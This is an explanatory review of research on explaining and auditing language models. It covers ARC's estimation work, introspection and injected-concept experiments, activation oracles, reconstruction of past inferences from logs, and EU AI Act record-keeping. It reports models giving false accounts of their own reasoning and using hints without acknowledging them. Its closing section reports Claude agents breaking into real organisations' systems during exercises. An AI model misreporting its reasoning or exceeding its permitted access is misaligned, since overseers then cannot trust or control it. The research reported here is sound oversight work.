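Matolcsi also worried that the search would use up its computation on discovering things the model hasn't learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. If the score favours deeper explanations, the search would score higher by rediscovering Newton's theory. Such discoveries could take far more computation than training did, and the search might run out of it before finding anything relevant to safety. ARC would need a score tied to what the model has learned, and Matolcsi wasn't sure that this idea made sense.

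Christiano answers that the explanation no longer has to divide a budget between questions. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the computation allowed. A single π, learned during training, should help answer typical questions about the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters, π would also have roughly a trillion parameters. A very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question.

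π leaves out details that follow no pattern, and the estimator works them out with more computation. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a circuit takes 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output. By chance, it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits. The explanation states only that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator checks as many of the 1,024 settings as its compute budget allows, up to all of them, and assumes the circuit outputs 1 for half of the rest.

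On this plan, a search would not need to derive gravity, because the explanation π has to capture only the structure that the model learned. Christiano acknowledges that the problem of deciding what to include remains for facts about the outside world. For those facts, ARC would try to learn everything needed to predict the model's training loss, a measure of its errors, and hopes that this would cover whatever the model could have learned.

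Matolcsi's other objection concerns behaviour that depends on outside tools. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success must include the fact that the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web, the explanation must include facts about what is on the web. ARC had answered that the explanation needs to include only the information the model has. Matolcsi objected that this might explain why the model expects to succeed, but not why it does.

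Christiano replied that ARC wants to explain the actual success rate, so the explanation has to include facts about the environment, such as a calculator's accuracy. ARC would learn these facts from data, much as ordinary machine learning does. He acknowledged that this part of the plan had received less attention. He also thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably fail even in well-defined computational settings, where it doesn't need to learn facts about the outside world.

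### Estimating a network's output without running it

ARC's clearest success so far involves networks that haven't been trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) with random weights. Its method uses a particular network's weights to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

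A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If each input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is therefore exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

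After the first layer, the values no longer follow a normal distribution, so the method describes them with cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The method estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order K. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ when n, the number of neurons in each layer, is large. A higher K therefore gives more accuracy in wide networks, but takes more computation.

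Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method reaches a sufficiently small target error about n times faster than sampling. The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its sum, but the main experiments used the rule in the example above. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4.

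The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, which matters if the event is a catastrophe. It estimated probabilities around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because ARC hasn't seriously optimised it for real hardware. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) calls for better methods and describes even ARC's work on random networks as incomplete, because its existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

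A more basic limit is that a random network has no learned structure, so π is empty and there is nothing to search for. The result shows that an estimator can beat sampling when it needs no explanation, but it doesn't test Christiano's argument about how hard it is to find one. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, where the inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation after each step of training.

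Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the lowest orders would miss them. ARC hopes to use an explanation to identify which ones the estimator should track. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

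ARC has also studied networks with a very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the second layer of weights. In 2025, it reported that an explanation could hold the coefficients ARC's estimator would need, and that a program could probably learn them while the network trained. ARC was still looking for an efficient way to turn those coefficients into an estimate.

Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, while Matolcsi had put the chance near zero. Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

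## Asking a language model to explain its earlier answer

ARC's plan needs a new kind of training, whereas anyone can ask a language model how it got an answer. The model's reply is a post-hoc explanation because the model writes it in a separate inference after finishing the answer. Nothing checks the reply against the computation that produced the answer, so a plausible explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing.

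### What the model can still reach

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, writes one token at a time. To copy information from earlier tokens, each attention head computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they copy. The program stores the keys and values so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

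If someone asks for an explanation in the same conversation, the model has the text so far and the stored keys and values. In a new session, it has only the text it is given, which may lack any reasoning the provider withheld. The same model could rebuild nearly the same keys and values by processing exactly the same text again, but that amounts to repeating the original run.

Even the stored keys and values leave things out, because each layer computes them from the output of the layer below. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered activations inside OLMo 3, an open language model whose larger version has 64 layers. They explain that only attention in the layers above the change can carry it to later tokens. The table applies this rule to any result that the model computes at one token.

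| Layer that computes the result | Layers that can read it at later tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 to 64 |
| 40 | 41 to 64 |
| 60 | 61 to 64 |
| 64 | none |

The last layer's output sets the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The program draws one of them, which the first layer then processes. When the model processes this new token, its early layers therefore receive what the late layers computed earlier only through the choice of token. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits, whereas each layer of this model outputs 5,120 numbers per token.

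This matters because the model needs further computation to interpret the question, find the relevant result and put it into words. In a 64-layer model, a result from layer 10 leaves 54 layers for these steps, while a result from layer 60 leaves four.

The random draw leaves no trace in the network except the chosen token. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the draw produces "no". Nothing the network computed explains why the answer was "no" instead of "yes". The temperature, a setting that makes the draws more or less random, also acts after the last layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

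### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it added 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activations with a recognisable meaning, and measured how features influenced one another. They found two parallel paths:

- One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
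- The other path worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when they traced how the model had produced the answer in that same conversation, they found the two parallel paths again.

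Further tests confirmed that the last-digit features affect what the model writes. One of them, the feature for "6 + 9", was also active when the model predicted the year 1995 in a journal citation. The volume number ended in 6, and the year before the journal was founded ended in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. Training produced the two paths it uses to add because they helped it predict the right digits. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying.

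It is unclear which kind of failure this was. The features for the last digit and the approximate size fed into later features, so the model had computed them before its last layer. Traces of them were probably still in the stored keys and values when the researchers asked their question. But the experiment didn't test whether the model could have put those traces into words.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also misstate the cause of that answer. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. Its features showed that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the reasoning consistently led to the new number. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model computed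 the root and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

### Explaining what one cannot observe

People also give wrong reasons for their choices. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares language models' explanations with those that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977. When asked why they preferred one item over another, healthy people gave plausible reasons that further investigation showed to be made up. Patients with certain brain injuries also make up explanations and believe them.

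Someone who can't observe the cause of a choice can still say what usually causes such choices. Similarly, a language model asked how it added two numbers can describe how people usually add. Such explanations are sometimes right, because the usual cause is sometimes the real one.

Chacón Sartori also tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 explained two systems, one of which it could observe much better than the other. In each task, the model repeatedly chose a change, explained why it would help and saw the resulting measurements. An explanation counted as right if the measurement it named changed as predicted.

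| Task | What the model could observe | Changes that helped | Explanations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making compiled programs run faster | indirect measurements of the hardware | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning the training of a small image network | the network's errors and gradients | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model explained that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when the data a processor needs isn't in its fast memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%.

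The model's explanations were right more than twice as often in the task where it could observe more. But the tasks also differed in how many possible changes the model could choose from, 12 in one and 24 in the other, and its training text probably contained more established advice about compilers. Chacón Sartori therefore doesn't claim that observability caused the difference. Both tasks also concerned outside systems, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a model explains its own past answers.

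### Hints that change the answer

A simpler way to test stated reasoning is to ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that suggests one of the options. If the model chooses that option only when the hint is included, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

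In these tests, the hint was still in the text when the model explained its answer, but the text didn't include the answer the model would have given without the hint. Researchers know that answer because they also ran the model without the hint, while the model has access only to the run with the hint.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of comparison to find causes that nobody had planted. Their program looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

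In one example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, said that the function call randomNum(10, 2) in a short piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs. It did so in only one run of 30 when the function's inputs were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", which had suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce.

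### Detecting a concept placed in the activations

To check whether a model can report on its own activations, researchers need to know what the right report would be. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, from October 2025, solves this by changing the activations deliberately:

1. The researchers record a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The difference represents the concept of bread.
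2. They tell the model that they may inject a thought, and ask whether it detects one. During some trials, they add the bread pattern to one of the model's layers.
3. They count a success only if the model says that it detects a thought and names the right concept. It must also report the detection before it mentions the concept, since otherwise it could infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the researchers used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one, so it wasn't just guessing "yes". The same injections also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model succeeded in only nine of 100 trials.

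Another of these experiments comes closer to asking about an earlier answer. The researchers showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. They then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said the word was an accident. But when the researchers added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern only after the word didn't have this effect. The model's reply therefore depended on stored information about what it had been about to say, but that information also led it to give a false explanation.

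Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested access to stored keys and values more directly in *Latent Introspection*. They added a concept to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. The text of that exchange was the same with or without the concept. They then removed the concept and asked the model whether one had been injected, so the only evidence of the injection was in the stored keys and values.

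With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how earlier activations could influence later tokens, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. In the most successful version of the test, it recognised "programming" almost every time but never "bread" or "cats".

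The controls rule out some kinds of guessing, but not all. The injections barely changed the answers to simple factual questions, and random patterns had almost no effect. But the injections shifted the answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several versions of the test, these answers shifted more than the answers about injection. The explanatory document doesn't always help, and in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

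### Noticing that something is unusual

A model can correctly report an injection without examining its own activations in any general way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that in the standard experiment, something is unusual in every trial with an injection. The paper adds trials in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, but nothing is injected into its activations.

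Two open models had passed the usual test, with few false alarms, but they often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the prompt" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. They may therefore have passed the usual test by reacting to anything odd.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict measurements of their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers trained the measurement on shuffled labels, which broke its link with the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell to nearly what they would get by always giving the most common answer.

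Rubin and colleagues show how easy it can be to locate a large disturbance. They gave nine short sentences to OLMo 3, altered its activations on one of them and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
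|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. The architecture alone can therefore carry traces of a disturbance to later tokens, where a simple classifier can find them. The disturbance in these tests was also four times as large as a typical activation. A model that locates such a disturbance may still be unable to report the ordinary causes of an answer.

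### Information that the model doesn't report

The early OLMo 3 results fit a rival account of why models explain themselves badly, in which the information is still available inside the network but training never taught the model to report it. If so, the remedy would be training rather than better records.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, could detect alterations to their own computation. The controls included runs with no alteration and a copy of the model that saw only the output text. Across 78,000 measurements, no model's yes-or-no reports were better than chance, but probes detected the alteration with 75% to 95.8% accuracy in two models. Ferrara also trained one model to report this kind of alteration. It then correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs, although the alterations were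 new to it.

One of the untrained models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its reported confidence was lower when Ferrara had altered its activations.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and probes could find it where the model formed its answer. Researchers could also train the model to name it correctly every time. Yet without that training, the model reported it hardly more often than the controls did.

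Some training may teach models not to report what they detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B responds to injected concepts. Some features make the model answer "no" by default, and an injection can activate other features that suppress them. The researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. When they removed the pattern of activations associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the signal for "yes" was strong around layer 60 of 64 but faded in the last few layers.

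These results make the rival account convincing for large, artificial disturbances. They are weaker evidence about ordinary answers, which may result from many small influences. A probe can learn to recognise a disturbance because researchers can label each run as altered or unaltered, but they can't label an everyday answer with its real reason unless they first find that reason by experiment. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. The rival account doesn't apply to a new session in which the model gets only part of the original text, because training can't restore the missing keys and values.

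### Explainers that read saved activations

If someone saved the activations from an inference, another program can examine them later. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about saved activations. Each oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. To query it, researchers write a prompt with a question and some placeholder tokens, then add the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at those tokens.

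In about a million training examples, the oracle had to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts, or predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. The last task needs no human labels, so any text can provide examples.

The researchers then tested oracles on models with secrets. In one test, they used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the prompts either. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another test, with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%.

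An explainer can still make things up when it has the activations:

- *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.
- *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.
- *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions make false claims about the original text, and further training doesn't make these less frequent.

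### Whether the gain comes from the activations or the training

An explainer that reads activations has information that an ordinary chatbot lacks, and it has practised describing that information. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare these two differences. The researchers trained several models to describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, using features with known descriptions as training examples. They then tested these explainers on new features and on whole activations, which the training hadn't included. Both tests are scored out of 100, but the scores measure different things, so only those in the same column are comparable.

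| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version), trained | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a larger version), trained | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B (an unrelated model), trained | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40 | 43 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 59 | 39 |

Training made a large difference on the kind of question it covered. Given the same information before and after training, Llama-3.1-8B raised its score for new features from 40 to 76. Its score for whole activations rose only from 43 to 50. On whole activations, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B did better than the trained Qwen3-8B and the trained larger Llama, so having similar internals mattered more than training.

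Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, meaning a model can explain its own internals better than other models can. But the earlier Llama did about as well as the target model, so the advantage seems to come from the two models using similar activations to represent similar things. Part of the larger model's disadvantage also came from having to translate activations into its own format. When the researchers trained this translation step in advance, the larger model's score for whole activations rose from 13 to 34.

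Whether activations help depends on what the text already reveals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that on some tasks used to test these explainers, a model can do as well with only the original input. This doesn't apply to the secret words, because the text doesn't contain them.

Reading activations hasn't so far helped identify the causes of models' everyday behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. In some tests, Claude could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that lists active features. None of these tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but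 hardly ever how they were connected. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

The researchers showed models their own transcripts and trained them to predict which edits would change their behaviour, using the measured results as the right answers. The models improved substantially on new cases, including questions with planted hints, which the training had not covered. They received no saved activations, but they could use whatever they computed while rereading the transcript. Training them to write full explanations, instead of answering yes or no about a proposed edit, gave weaker and mixed results.

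Researchers still disagree about whether models have any special insight into their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour better than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgments matched the probabilities it gave to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

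## Reconstructing a past inference from its records

Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a loan had no early repayment fee. Weeks later, an investigator wants to know why. The model's own explanation may be wrong, so the investigator tries to reconstruct the original inference from the records that the bank and the model's provider kept.

An investigator with complete records of a past inference can recompute nearly everything that happened inside the network, but more computation often can't make up for missing records.

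### What determined the output

| What determined the output | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Nobody can recompute the inference, and a newer version of the model would compute something different. |
| The exact input tokens, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Nobody can recompute the activations, and many different inputs could have led to the same output. |
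| Documents and tool results that the model received | The investigator can request them again, but a web page or database may have changed. |
| Sampling settings and random draws | A new run may choose different words, but the recorded answer still shows which words the original run chose. |
| Numerical routines and hardware | The results differ slightly because of rounding. |

An investigator can use these records for a rerun or a recomputation. In a rerun, the model receives the original prompt and writes a new answer. In a recomputation, it processes the original prompt and answer together without generating any new text.

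A recomputation doesn't need the random draws, because the recorded answer contains their results. It recovers the activations at every token, up to rounding, and the probability of each possible next token. The bank's investigator could see, for example, whether the word "no" in "no fee" had a probability of 99% or 51%. They could also search for the words or the circuit that led to the answer, as they could have on the day the model gave it.

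Keeping the text and the weights takes far less space than keeping the activations. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers per token, and store each number in 2 bytes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token

A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore produces 13 gigabytes of activations, while its text takes up about 40 kilobytes. A service that processes a billion tokens a day would produce 1.3 petabytes of activations and 4 gigabytes of text. The activation figures count only each layer's output. The intermediate values inside the layers would take up even more space.

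The weights of a model this size, roughly 70 billion parameters, take up 140 gigabytes. The activations from 11 such conversations take up about as much space, but one copy of the weights is enough to recompute the activations from all the model's conversations.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A rerun of a language model often doesn't reproduce the original answer, even at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions.

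Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different totals, depending on the order in which they were added.

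A language model normally needs no operation whose order depends on which part of the graphics processor finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit. Its work shows that adding up parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, a common explanation for why the same input can produce different outputs, isn't the main cause.

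The main cause is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. When a batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The answer to one user's request can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

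To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model wrote 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

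The lab then rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up many numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 answers identical, but it also made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, though the lab had not put much effort into optimising it.

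LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built on this fix. Besides batch size, the number and type of graphics processors can also change a model's answers at temperature 0, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worst in models that write out their reasoning, because a tiny rounding difference early on can change the reasoning that follows. An investigator who wants an exact rerun therefore needs the original hardware and software as well as a fixed order of addition.

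Rounding matters much less in a recomputation. The recorded text determines every token, so a small difference can't change a word and then the rest of the answer. For one of the eight answers that said "New York City", a recomputation would show that this continuation and "Queens" were almost equally probable. It wouldn't show why "New York City" came out ahead in that run, because that depended on rounding, which depended on how busy the server was. Few investigators would need to know that, but those who did would need a record of the other users' requests.

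### Recovering text from saved activations

An investigator may instead have saved activations but not the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that the activations almost always identify the text. If a transformer starts with random weights and is trained in the ordinary way, the probability that any two different prompts produce exactly the same activations at their last token is zero. The proof assumes that the network's components are smooth functions. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical representations.

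The proof concerns exact numbers, but computers round them, so Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts in six models. None of the roughly five billion pairs matched.

Knowing that only one text fits the activations doesn't make it easy to find. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible texts of ten tokens. But a transformer's activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so a program can recover the text one token at a time:

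1. It tries different tokens in the first position until one reproduces the saved activations there.
2. It keeps that token and does the same for the second position.
3. It continues until it reaches the end of the text.

This takes at most 320,000 tries for ten tokens. The program that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote, SIPIT, also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered every prompt in these tests exactly:

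| Model | Prompts | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, with weights rounded to 4 bits | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 549 seconds |

Trying tokens in random order on GPT-2 small also worked, but took more than an hour per prompt. On Mistral-7B, SIPIT tried only about 60 of the 32,000 tokens at each position.

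The method needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. It still works with rounding errors if they are less than half the distance between the activations for the two most similar candidate tokens. The last token's activations alone are enough to identify the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method for that case to future work.

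The choice of search affects the result. A second method, from Słowikowski and Majewski's *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), uses gradient descent to adjust an imaginary token until it reproduces the saved activations, and only then looks for a real token near it. On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 small, this method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when it considered the 2,000 nearest tokens, and 97.5% when it considered 10,000 and took twice as many steps. Most of the errors therefore occurred because the search missed the right token. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all of the prompts and was 27 to 47 times faster.

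The program can also detect its own errors without access to the original text. It runs the model on the tokens it has chosen and compares the results with the saved activations. After a wrong token, the mismatch was around ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct text. Most searches for explanations have no such test, because nobody has a record of the true explanation's effects.

These results also mean that deleting users' conversations doesn't protect their privacy if a company keeps the activations. Anyone who has those activations and the model's weights may be able to recover the conversations word for word.

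### Text that investigators can't get

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some providers show users only a summary of it. The full reasoning is part of the input to every word of the answer, so an outside investigator who has only the summary can't recompute the activations behind it. If 500 tokens are missing and the vocabulary contains 100,000, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible texts. Most are nonsense, but many sensible ones would lead to the same answer, and the investigator couldn't identify the one the model wrote by searching through them. The provider can still recompute the inference if it kept the full text.

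Once a provider retires an old model, outsiders can no longer run it, and if the provider deletes the weights, nobody can. A provider may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so a log that contains only that name may not show which weights to use.

AI agents use tools to carry out long tasks. When a task's history grows too long for the model to process, many agents replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. To recompute a later step, an investigator needs the summary, because that is what the model received. They also need the original text to check whether the summary left out something important, but that text is lost if the agent saved only its current context.

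The results from an agent's tools can be equally hard to recover. A search engine may return different pages a week later, and an agent can't delete the same file twice. Unless someone logged the original results, a rerun needs substitutes for them.

Finally, companies delete logs to save money or protect users' privacy. If the bank deleted its chatbot's logs after 30 days, the investigator might have only a customer's screenshot, which would show the wrong answer but not the system prompt or the retrieved documents. The investigator couldn't tell from the screenshot whether the chatbot had retrieved an outdated price list or had retrieved the right one and failed to use it.

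### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep some of these records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and those in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for both groups because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

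| Rule | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
| Logs for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation of a decision | 2 August 2026, though the definition of high-risk systems applies only later |

Systems already on the market when the logging rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Any of these systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

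Under the Act's current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. According to the institute's copy of Article 19, providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the Act by the company BAUER GROUP, lists the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

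These logs may not be enough to recompute an inference. The appliedAI Institute, which advises companies on the Act, points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 has a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input data that led to a match and who checked the result. The list doesn't include the model version or inputs that led to no match. If the system failed to recognise someone, the company may therefore have no record of the image.

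Many companies record more than this. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) describes typical logs as containing inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions, times and errors. With the exact tokens and the right weights, such logs would be enough to recompute the inference. The paper argues that they still fall short of Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for a task or for checking it. Even a perfect recomputation of the model's activations wouldn't reveal that confusion.

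Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the right covers decisions based on most of the uses in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

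The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The amendments kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

Article 86 also requires much less than an account of what the model computed. A bank could probably comply by explaining that a model had scored the application, that a low income and recent missed payments had lowered the score, and that an employee had made the final decision. To be sure those were the real reasons, the bank would have to run further tests on the model. If it rents the model from another company, it may not have the weights or the full logs.

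### How Anthropic investigated four break-ins

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an investigator can learn when nearly all the records exist.

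A search for incidents can miss one even when a record of it exists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes three incidents found in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. An AI agent had helped decide which transcripts to include, and the selection missed a set of exercises that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those exercises, which had happened in January but was not covered by the first scan. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

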